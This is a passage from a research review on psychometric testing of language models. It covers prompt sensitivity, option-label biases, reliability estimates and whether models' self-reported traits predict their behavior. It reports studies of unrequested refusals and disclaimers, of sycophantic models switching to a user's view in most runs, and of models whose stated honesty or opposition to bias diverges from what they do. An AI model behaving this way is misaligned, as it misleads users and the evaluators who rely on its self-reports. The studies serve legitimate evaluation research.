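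These results cast doubt on default scores but do not invalidate all of them. The 81 to 90 percent refers to differences between models, and similar training could give many models similar traits, which would leave bias as the main difference between them. This only partly defends the scores, because the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the middle of the scale instead of at a clearly agreeable or calm level.

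Balanced questionnaires also cancel most of the bias when the researcher averages the items:

Error in the trait score = bias × (1 − 2 × share of reverse-keyed items)

For neuroticism, 45 percent of the IPIP-NEO's items are reverse-keyed, so a bias of 0.7 points shifts the score by only 0.07 points. On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, it would shift the score by 0.7. The average can be nearly right even when the answers contradict each other, if the bias is steady across items.

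More capable models were less biased. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the 46 open models, size made little difference.

Questionnaires about what language models do may produce more consistent answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. About half of the 240 rating-scale items were reverse-keyed. The answers of 25 models, with no persona, formed five factors with alphas of at least 0.93, and separate analyses of the two halves of the data found nearly the same factors. High alphas were easier to reach because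 Contreras kept only the 100 items that fitted a factor well and reversed items according to their correlations in the data.

Contreras also asked about the same habits with scenario questions, in which the model chose one of four possible responses. Items agreed closely within one format, but the models that scored high on the rating-scale items did not tend to score high on the scenarios. The average correlation between the two formats was −0.07.

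## Whether equivalent prompts give the same score

A model's answers can agree with each other under one prompt and still change when a researcher rewords that prompt. The second premise in the argument for measurement is that prompts with the same meaning give the same score. *From Prompts to Constructs* treats equivalent prompts as parallel forms, the psychologists' term for equivalent versions of a test.

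Reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything else, because the correlation between a test and another measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A trait score with a reliability of 0.40 can have a correlation of at most about 0.63 with behavior, however closely the trait itself is related to that behavior. Established questionnaires for people usually have reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90.

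### Changes that should not affect the score

| Change | Example | Why it produces a parallel form |
|---|---|---|
| Item order | Asking about parties before or after tidiness | Each item asks the same thing wherever it appears |
| Option order | Listing "very accurate" first or last | The respondent chooses from the same five answers |
| Option labels | A to E, or 1 to 5 | The label only names an answer that the prompt also gives in words |
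| Paraphrase | "Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say" | Both phrases describe the same habit |
| Task instruction | "How accurately does this describe you?" or "How much do you agree?" | Both ask whether the statement fits the respondent |

Some of these pairs are closer in meaning than others. Reversing the options changes none of the words, but a paraphrase is never exact. For example, "has a lot to say" differs from "talks a lot", because a person may have a lot to say and rarely say it. Labels can also carry meaning. People usually read a 5 as a better rating than a 1, so a prompt that uses 5 for the strongest disagreement could cause confusion.

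Repeating an identical prompt is a much easier test than switching to an equivalent one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms. For five of the six models, scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 percent between runs, and 30 percent of item-condition combinations got the same score in all 50 runs. A model can be this consistent with each of two equivalent prompts and still give a different score for each.

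### Early tests of templates and option order

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) ran an early test of this premise. They took three prompts from earlier studies, including studies by Jiang and colleagues and Miotto and colleagues, and used each one to give the 300-item IPIP-NEO to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models. One prompt labels the options with letters and another with numbers. The third asks for a number from 1 ("agree") to 5 ("disagree") without describing the numbers in between. The researchers also reversed the options or the scale in each prompt. The table shows ChatGPT's scores.

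| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Letters, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbers | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbers, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Bare scale | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Bare scale, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

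ChatGPT's extraversion score ranged from 2.47 to 4.57, depending on the prompt. Scores differed statistically significantly between prompts in 29 of 30 tests for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 of 30 for the Llama 2 models. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with studies of people, in which reversing the options made no difference. They also argue that nobody can say which prompt is best, because a question about the model itself has no correct answer.

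However, these figures probably exaggerate how far the traits moved. In each row of the table, all five traits have similar scores, and neuroticism rises and falls with the rest. One Llama 2 result suggests a scoring error. With the reversed letters, the 13B model had a neuroticism score of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 0.00, so all 60 items scored 4. About 45 percent of those items are reverse-keyed, so a model that always chose the same option should have received a mixture of 4s and 2s. Most likely, the researchers did not reverse the scores of these items. If so, the table shows how strongly ChatGPT agreed with statements in general, and correct scoring would have cancelled much of the variation.

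The researchers may also have compared ChatGPT's raw scores in the two bare-scale rows without adjusting for the reversed scale. Subtracting the original scores from 6 gives 3.43, 3.47, 3.53, 3.32 and 3.48, all within 0.17 of the scores with the scale reversed, so ChatGPT may have given nearly the same answers both times. The Llama 2 models don't show this pattern, so their answers did depend on the direction of the scale. The experiment is good evidence that equivalent prompts can change a model's answers, but weak evidence about how much its traits change.

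A model can also pass the option-order test even if its answers don't depend on the statements it is rating. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reports that the models whose answers stayed the same when the options were reversed tended to give a single response to most or all of the statements. The researchers then replaced the statement with an empty string to see what a model would answer with nothing to rate. They conclude that these models were not taking the statements into account.

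### A preference for the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied option labels with questions from outside personality testing. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to ask people about such things as their sex, income and health insurance. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers presented the answers in many different orders, so that each answer appeared next to each label, and calculated:

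A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" − 1 ÷ (number of options)

For a question with two options, a model that chooses "A" half the time has a bias of 0, and one that chooses "A" whatever it stands for has a bias of 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. It remained when the researchers moved the option labelled "A" away from the top of the list, so the models were responding partly to the letter itself.

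Averaging over all the orders removes this bias. After averaging, the base models' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options for every question. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census data, but they were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. An even spread may be reasonable when a model has no sex or income to report, and personality items might produce clearer preferences. But these results show that what looks like a preference can be almost entirely a reaction to the labels.

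Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found related biases in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The models judged which of two sets of items, such as countries, was more similar to a third. According to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), the models chose the first option 63 percent of the time and the option labeled "B" over the one labeled "C" 74 percent of the time. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not reduce either bias.

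### 2,500 versions of one questionnaire

The main evidence for stable scores comes from Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They combined five task instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, for a total of 2,500 settings. They gave each model the 44-item Big Five Inventory once in every setting at temperature zero, with 17 to 27 items per prompt in random order. The five instructions include all three templates that Gupta and colleagues used.

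The table gives each model's mean score, with the standard deviation across the 2,500 settings in brackets. The last column gives the standard deviation between people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.31 (0.44) | 4.15 (0.53) | 3.94 (0.75) | 3.77 (0.87) | (0.7) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.15 (0.39) | 4.08 (0.48) | 4.19 (0.67) | 4.50 (0.80) | (0.7) |
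| Extraversion | 3.89 (0.43) | 3.55 (0.52) | 3.15 (0.78) | 3.58 (0.82) | (0.9) |
| Agreeableness | 4.13 (0.38) | 4.22 (0.46) | 4.07 (0.65) | 4.30 (0.81) | (0.7) |
| Neuroticism | 2.35 (0.42) | 2.36 (0.52) | 2.13 (0.73) | 1.48 (0.72) | (0.8) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo has stable traits, because its scores vary less between prompts than scores vary between people. They also found no significant change in nearly all of its trait scores when they repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024. They describe GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini as consistent too, but this is hard to accept for GPT-4 Turbo, because its scores vary between prompts about as much as scores vary between people.

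A comparison with human variation can also make a model look more reliable than it is. A rough estimate of reliability is:

Reliability = (spread between respondents)² ÷ ((spread between respondents)² + (spread between prompts)²)

The four models are much more alike than people are. The standard deviation between their mean scores is between 0.10 and 0.41, depending on the trait, and for every trait it is smaller than the spread within each model. Changing the prompt therefore moved the score at least as much as switching to another model, which contradicts the second premise for scores from a single prompt. Even if models differed in openness as much as people do, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the reliability of a score from a single prompt would be 0.72 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.39 for GPT-4 Turbo.

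The averages are much more precise because each covers 2,500 settings, so GPT-4 Turbo's lower neuroticism score is a real difference for this collection of prompts. Part of the spread comes from changes that do not keep the prompts strictly equivalent, especially translation. Nearly all the outlying results for GPT-3.5 Turbo came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that numbered the options in descending order.

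The disagreement with Gupta and colleagues may come from the scoring of reverse-keyed items or from the level at which each study made its comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared one prompt with another. Huang and colleagues compared the average of the 500 settings that shared an instruction with the average of the other 2,000, so the effects of labels, languages and option orders could cancel out. On that comparison, no instruction changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean by more than 0.14 points. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier study took the most common answer from 5 or 10 samples, whereas they used averages. This explanation is less likely because it misdescribes the earlier study, which collected answers at a temperature of almost zero and mentioned repeated sampling only as an alternative that would give the same result.

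Paraphrasing the items had a larger effect. Two of the five versions produced average extraversion scores about 0.44 points apart, even though the researchers had checked that the rewritten items kept their meaning. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that the stability may come from questionnaire text in the training data rather than from a trait. The paraphrases reduce this concern but do not remove it, because a model may still recognise a reworded Big Five item.

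### Question order, reasoning and conversation history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested a wider range of model sizes, from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They presented the work, called PERSIST, at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. The abstract lists 25 models, all open-source, but the methods section lists 29, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are not open-source.

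The models answered the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad one question at a time, with earlier questions and answers still in the conversation. The researchers repeated this with the questions in 250 random orders and, in another experiment, with 100 paraphrases of each question. Larger models' answers to the same question varied less across runs, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

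This figure is for single questions, so it can't be compared directly with the trait-score figures from Huang and colleagues. If the answers to nine questions varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 ÷ √9 = 0.1. Answers in a shared conversation influence one another, so the real figure could be higher. The larger models also gave more extreme answers, and Tosato and colleagues point out that an answer near the end of the scale has less room to vary.

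Several changes that might be expected to steady the answers had mixed or opposite effects:

- **Reasoning.** Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering usually varied more. For OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, variation grew with the amount of reasoning.
- **Conversation history.** Keeping earlier answers in the prompt made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters more variable and larger ones steadier. Only four models were in the larger group.
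- **Personas.** Playing a Buddhist monk made answers steadier than playing a helpful assistant, while playing a person with schizophrenia made them less steady.
- **Questions adapted to language models.** Rewriting items about human life, such as replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference to the variation.

The result for reasoning should be read with caution because this experiment used a temperature of 0.6, while the others used zero. Each run therefore combined a new question order with new random draws, and in a long chain of reasoning there are more points at which a random draw can change the final answer. Repeating each order several times would show how much of the variation was due to chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises the usual alternative, one answer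 per prompt at temperature zero, because it hides how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

The mixed result for conversation history agrees with the CAPE experiments. Studies of longer conversations also disagree. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, scores rose over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue for four of five models. *Stable Personas* (2026) found almost no change in self-reports between the 6th and 18th turns, although observers' ratings of the strongest personas declined. These studies used different personas and questionnaires, so neither result can be generalized to all conversations.

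### Comparing prompt artifacts with the persona

Rewording a prompt can change scores, but researchers also need to know whether that change is large compared with the differences they want to measure. Schwager and colleagues compared the two by varying the persona as well as the wording. They used five personas from a public collection of invented Americans, including Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga, mentors people in her community and puts off reviewing her finances.

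Changing the persona should change the answers, but changing four other parts of the prompt should not: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item and the option symbols. The researchers used five versions of each. The symbols were ordinary numbers, Roman numerals, capital letters, small letters and the set x1 to x5. Combining the versions gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 equivalent prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 per item across all five personas.

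Because the researchers kept the probability of every option, they had to compare whole sets of probabilities. They used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves, to turn one set into the other. On an ordered scale, it is easy to calculate from cumulative probabilities, where each option's cumulative probability is the probability of that option or any lower one:

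Distance = sum of the differences between the cumulative probabilities, ignoring minus signs

In this made-up example, two equivalent prompts give different probabilities for the same item.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Prompt A, cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Prompt B, cumulative | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
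| Difference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The distance is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, or half a step on the scale. The average answers, 3.9 and 3.4, also differ by 0.5, but the distance can be above zero even when the averages are equal. For example, if one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another splits it equally between 2 and 4, both averages are 3 and the distance is 1.

For the same persona and Big Five Inventory item, rewording the prompt changed the answer by an average of 0.50 steps on the answer scale for Ministral 3 3B, the lowest figure, and 1.05 steps for Qwen3 0.6B, the highest. Answers generally varied less in the larger Llama and Qwen models than in the smallest ones in those families, but in the Ministral and Gemma families they varied least in the smallest model. Low variation is not always a good sign, because if a model ignores part of the prompt, changes to that part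 won't affect its answers.

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explains. They measured the total variation from the squared distances between all the prompts, and compared it with the variation that remained among prompts with the same version of a part:

Share explained by a part = (total variation − remaining variation) ÷ total variation

Artifact share = (sum of the shares of the four equivalent parts) ÷ (the same sum + share of the persona)

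Suppose the persona explains 20 percent of the variation, the task instruction 15 percent, the option symbols 10 percent, the item wording 3 percent and the persona wording 2 percent. The four equivalent parts together explain 30 percent, so the artifact share is 30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60 percent. The remaining 50 percent of the variation comes from combinations of parts, such as an instruction that has a different effect with letters than with numbers, and is not counted in the artifact share.

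For most models and most items, the artifact share was above 50 percent. Changing the task instructions or option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instructions, and Llama models to the symbols. The persona explained more of the variation in larger models, but some items were still above 50 percent even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact share of 80 to 100 percent in most models.

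An artifact share above 50 percent means that the other four parts of the prompt together explain more than the persona does. If all five parts explained the same amount, the share would be 80 percent. In the example above, it is 60 percent even though the persona explains more than any other single part. A share above 50 percent is still a serious problem for a researcher who chose those four parts arbitrarily, but it doesn't mean that the persona had no effect.

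### Objections to the artifact figures

The personas may have been too weak a comparison. An interest in yoga and photography is some evidence of openness, but not of whether a person agrees with "I'll say anything to get what I want", an item from the Short Dark Triad. A low share for the persona is therefore reasonable, because the descriptions give the model no reason to answer differently. Prompts such as "You are extremely introverted" and "You are extremely extraverted" would probably produce a much larger persona share. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that thin personas may have made the artifacts look more dominant.

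Some of the equivalent versions also differ in meaning. One version of Antonia's description mentions "the heavy weight of economic pressure", whereas the original says only that she delays looking at her finances. That could justify a higher neuroticism score, but rewording the persona had one of the smaller effects, so these differences cannot explain the main result. Differences between the task instructions matter more. In one version the model has to match "your description", which refers to the persona, and in another it has to choose the option that best fits "your personality". The researchers regard the instructions as equivalent almost by definition, but a model could reasonably give the persona more weight under the first.

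*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have overstated how sensitive models are to prompts by scoring answers too rigidly. The team tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. When they took the most probable option as Gemma 2's answer, its accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how similarly they ranked the four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

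This objection is partly justified because Schwager and colleagues also used token probabilities. They reply that Qwen3 8B and 14B put almost all their probability on the permitted options, yet had average distances of 0.63 and 0.58. Poor formatting therefore cannot explain the sensitivity of those two models. The models might still have written different answers from the ones implied by their probabilities, but Tosato and colleagues scored written answers and also found substantial variation.

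Benchmark questions also differ from questionnaire items. A judge can recognise "Paris" and "the capital of France" as the same answer, but 2 and 4 on a Likert scale are different answers. Knowing the right answer may also keep a model's responses consistent across prompts, an effect that questions about the model itself lack. Even on the benchmark questions, human annotators judged the answers from the 12 templates to be all correct or all incorrect in only 73 percent of cases. A rigid method of reading answers from the output can inflate the measured sensitivity to prompts, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

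### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | ChatGPT and Llama 2 | Personality |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | 43 models, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama 3 | Census |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B | Personality |
| Brucks and Toubia | GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 | Similarity comparisons |
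| Hua and colleagues | Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Benchmarks with correct answers |
| Tosato and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and 3, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and two Claude models | Personality |
| Schwager and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4, up to 14 billion parameters | Personality |

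None of these studies systematically varied the prompt for a leading model released in 2026. The newest family in the table, Gemma 4, is from that year, but the researchers tested only two small versions. Fedorinina and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, but the stability they found was between runs and temperatures, not between equivalent prompts. The newest proprietary models in the table are two Claude models from 2025, which Tosato and colleagues included only in the reasoning experiment.

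Larger models gave steadier scores in PERSIST, and the leading models of 2026 may be steadier still. But GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's across the same 2,500 settings, so newer models are not always steadier. The second premise is therefore false for single-prompt scores from many of the models tested, and unresolved for the strongest current models.

### Averaging over equivalent prompts

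The simplest remedy is to use many equivalent prompts and average the scores. If the prompts are a random sample from a large set, the typical error of the average is:

Error of the average = spread between prompts ÷ √(number of prompts)

When scores from equivalent prompts have a spread of 0.8 points, close to GPT-4 Turbo's, the score from a single prompt has a typical error of 0.8. Averaging over 16 prompts reduces the error to 0.2, and averaging over 64 reduces it to 0.1. The prompts need to vary in several ways at once, because 64 paraphrases of an item with the same instruction and labels would average out the effect of the paraphrasing but not those of the instruction and labels.

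Option order is easy to balance by listing the options in each direction equally often. Brucks and Toubia recommend combining results from differently worded and ordered prompts. Columbia Business School reports that the models in their larger experiment chose the first option about 64 percent of the time, and that combining the results brought this to almost exactly 50 percent. This cancelled out the bias, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers meant anything, because a model that always chose the first option would also reach 50 percent. On a personality questionnaire, such a model would average 3 and score as moderate on every trait.

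Researchers should therefore report the spread as well as the average. Crainic, Yee and Koh go further in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* with specification curve analysis, in which the researcher lists every defensible combination of choices, including the model, persona, wording, temperature and number of examples, and calculates how much variation each choice explains. They applied it to 2,592 combinations across six models, using questions from a 2024 survey of American voters. For personality, the same method could show whether a claim such as "model A is more extraverted than model B" holds with nearly all reasonable prompts or only a few. It would also make it harder to publish only the prompt that gave the most interesting result.

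Schwager and colleagues propose averaging a persona's answers over all 625 equivalent prompts and comparing the result with real people's answers, but they have not tested this. The comparison would show whether the part of the answer that stays the same across wordings is accurate.

Averaging scores across prompts cannot remove a bias that all the prompts share. If every prompt makes it obvious that the questions are a personality test, they may all push the scores in the same flattering direction. The average also depends on which prompts the researcher includes, and there is no agreed set. An average can describe behavior that never occurs, such as a score of 3 when half the prompts give 2 and the other half give 4.

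A stable average can also be wrong. *From Prompts to Constructs* compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it shows its maximum reading every time even though the water is hotter. A personality questionnaire could likewise give a steady score to a model that lacks the trait, because every answer has to fall between 1 and 5.

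## Whether stated traits predict what the model does

The third premise is that a trait score predicts what the model does outside the questionnaire. The party essays and status updates showed that a prompt naming a trait can change what a model writes. In those tests, however, the researchers had put the trait into the prompt. To make a prediction, a researcher has to read the score first and then say how the model will act.

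### How well traits predict behavior in people

Broad traits only weakly predict single actions, even in people. An extravert, for example, can leave a party early for many reasons. Kocielnik and colleagues note that correlations between a trait and a specific behavior rarely exceed 0.20. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.20 explains only 4 percent of the differences in behavior. How strongly people say they intend to do a particular thing is a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.47 with doing it, which explains 22 percent of the variation.

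A weak link between a language model's stated traits and its behavior is therefore not enough to reject the premise that stated traits predict behavior. The premise becomes doubtful if the links are clearly weaker than in people, or if they run in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one.

"Predict" can also mean different things for a model:

- **Between models.** Models with higher scores act differently from models with lower ones.
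- **Between runs of one model.** When a model's score is higher than usual, its behavior changes too.
- **Within a profile.** The traits on which a model scores highest are the ones its responses show most.

A questionnaire could pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### Big Five scores and five measures of behavior

*The Personality Illusion* tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They also did tasks that the researchers adapted from psychology:

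- **Risk-taking.** In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards bring rewards and bad cards bring penalties.
- **Stereotyping.** The model matches terms for two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names, with words like "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review. This gives two measures: whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree.
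- **Sycophancy.** The model gives its view on a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers record whether it switches.

The study ran each model 27 times, repeating each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures three times. For each model and task, it then checked whether trait scores were related to behavior in the direction that research on people predicts. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more.

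About 24 percent of the links between stated traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the same direction as in humans, and chance would give 50 percent. Across all links, the share in the expected direction ranged from 45 percent for neuroticism to 62 percent for agreeableness. The share was higher for some large models (64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B), but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

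The low human benchmark does not fully explain this. If every true correlation were 0.10, a sample of 27 runs would show the right sign about 69 percent of the time, and at 0.20, about 84 percent of the time.

This test was hard to pass, though, because a model answered the questionnaire in one session and did the tasks in others, and only the settings connected a score with an action. Without personas, a model's trait scores vary between sessions mostly at random, as the near-zero correlation for openness showed, and random variation cannot predict anything. A model with perfectly stable agreeableness would also fail, because its score would never change.

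The researchers then assigned traits, using three prompting methods from earlier studies. They gave models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, and gave them a self-regulated persona and measured risk-taking. They then estimated how well each score predicted whether the model had received the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in stated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by between 37 and 81, depending on the prompting method. The figure was between 0.95 and 1.38 for sycophancy and between 0.87 and 1.22 for risk-taking, where 1 means the score gives no information. One of the sycophancy results was statistically significant, so the prompts had some effect on behavior, but they changed what the models said about their traits far more.

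### Questionnaire profiles and ordinary responses

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares questionnaire scores with responses to everyday requests in eight open models from four families. The dataset has 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, with five possible responses to each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each response was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about themselves. A response counts as agreeable if these ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's agreeableness scores.

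The researchers built a second profile for each model from these responses:

1. They gave the model a question and calculated the log-probability of each response.
2. For each trait, they averaged the log-probabilities of the responses linked to it, first within each question and then across questions.
3. They ranked the five traits by these averages and compared the ranking with the one from the questionnaire.

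They did the same for ten values. The table gives the average rank correlation across the eight models.

| Comparison | Big Five traits | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Long questionnaire and responses | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Short questionnaire and responses | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Scores from two questionnaires match each other much more closely than either set matches the models' responses. For individual models, the correlation between the long Big Five questionnaire and the responses ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Each correlation means little on its own because it compares rankings of only five traits, but the overall difference in agreement is statistically significant.

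The researchers used the human data to check whether the questionnaires and the responses measured related things. They worked out the links between traits and responses from four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. People identified more with the responses that fitted their own questionnaire scores, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement between the models' scores and their responses.

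The agreement between items on the same trait also disappeared in the models' responses. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the trait an item belongs to explained 49 percent of the variation in the models' item scores, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance. For the responses, it explained no more than chance. The obvious trait words in the questionnaire are part of the reason. With the rewritten items, which omit those words, the 49 percent fell to 24 percent, and the questionnaire profiles moved somewhat closer to the response profiles.

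Role prompts produced the same split between questionnaire answers and responses. The researchers told seven of the models to answer as a member of a demographic group, such as someone over 80 or a left-wing voter, and compared the change in values with real differences between such groups in a European survey. Changes on the 40-item values questionnaire resembled the human differences, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. For changes in the models' responses, the average was −0.03.

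The method is limited because the probability of a fixed response depends on its length and phrasing as well as the attitude it expresses. The gap remained when the researchers corrected for length, but the model might never write any of the five responses itself. When they mixed the five with ten responses the model had written, the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15, so the fixed responses were plausible. They are still a substitute for text the model writes freely.

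### Asking about one specific intention

Kocielnik and colleagues, the team behind *The Personality Illusion* plus one new author, re-examined that paper's negative result. Apart from the models themselves, it had two possible causes. The Big Five may be too broad to predict behavior on a single task, or using separate sessions may have removed whatever connected the answers to the behavior. They varied both the traits measured and the use of separate sessions, testing 11 models in the same four areas of risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy.

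As an alternative to the Big Five, the study used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people act on an intention, and that this intention depends on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on the theory ask about one action in one setting. A Big Five item might ask whether the respondent is cautious, whereas one of these items asks how much the model agrees with the statement "I intend to flip cards carefully" in this game.

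For each task, the researchers wrote questions about two opposite policies, such as relying on independent judgment and deferring to others when uncertain. A model rated one policy and then did the task. The behavior score measures how closely its actions fitted the policy it had rated. Each model had about 54 observations per task, from 27 combinations of settings and two policies. No prompt told the models to act consistently with their answers.

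Within one conversation, the average correlation between stated traits and behavior was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, close to the correlation between people's intentions and their behavior. The researchers left stereotyping out of this average because the stereotyping test is meant to detect associations that people do not control deliberately.

The Big Five predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. On these three tasks, the best trait had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were statistically significant, fewer than the 4 or 5 expected by chance, and only one of the 3 was in the expected direction. The human benchmark does not explain this result, because about 27 of the 88 should have been significant if the true correlation had been 0.20 throughout. Unreliable scores don't fully explain it either, since with personas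 the models' Big Five answers agreed with one another as well as people's do.

The comparison still gives the specific questions an advantage, because they describe the behavior just before the model has to show it, which Big Five items do not. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy after rating it. After rating independent judgment, the models almost never gave in to the opposing opinion. Some of the 0.40 therefore comes from the questionnaire changing the behavior, much as a model's earlier answers influence its later ones.

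The correlation also varied widely around the average from model to model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall correlation of 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of −0.53, so when it reported more of a trait, it tended to show less of it.

### Moving the task to a separate conversation

To remove this influence, the researchers gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The table uses each model's attitude score for honesty and its intention score for the other tasks. The last column shows whether behavior stayed the same between the two arrangements.

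| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No significant change | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

When the questions were no longer in the conversation, the link between stated traits and behavior mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, so it was their behavior that changed. Several models switched their view close to 0 percent of the time when the questions were still in the conversation, and 75 to 100 percent of the time when they were not. Models that give way to almost any user would have passed a safety test that put the questions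 and the task in one conversation. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

Stereotyping looks like the most stable result, but the correlation is negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people whose bias persists or grows when they try to suppress it. The scoring allows a simpler explanation. Suppose a model strongly endorses unbiased sorting, gives fast intuitive sorting a low rating, and makes the same stereotyped choices every time. Its behavior would be a poor fit for the policy it endorsed and a good fit for the one it rejected, so the correlation would be strongly negative even though neither its bias nor its opinions of the policies had changed. On this reading, stronger intentions don't produce more bias, but a model's stated opposition to bias is still no guide to its behavior.

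The researchers also replaced the varied settings with 30 personas to test whether a clearer identity would bring the models' self-reports closer to their behavior. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75 percent of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that had lacked a clear link between self-reports and behavior gained one, and the correlation for honesty weakened. A company that gives its chatbot a persona could therefore get a very consistent self-description that does little to predict how the chatbot will act.

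### Questions about what language models do
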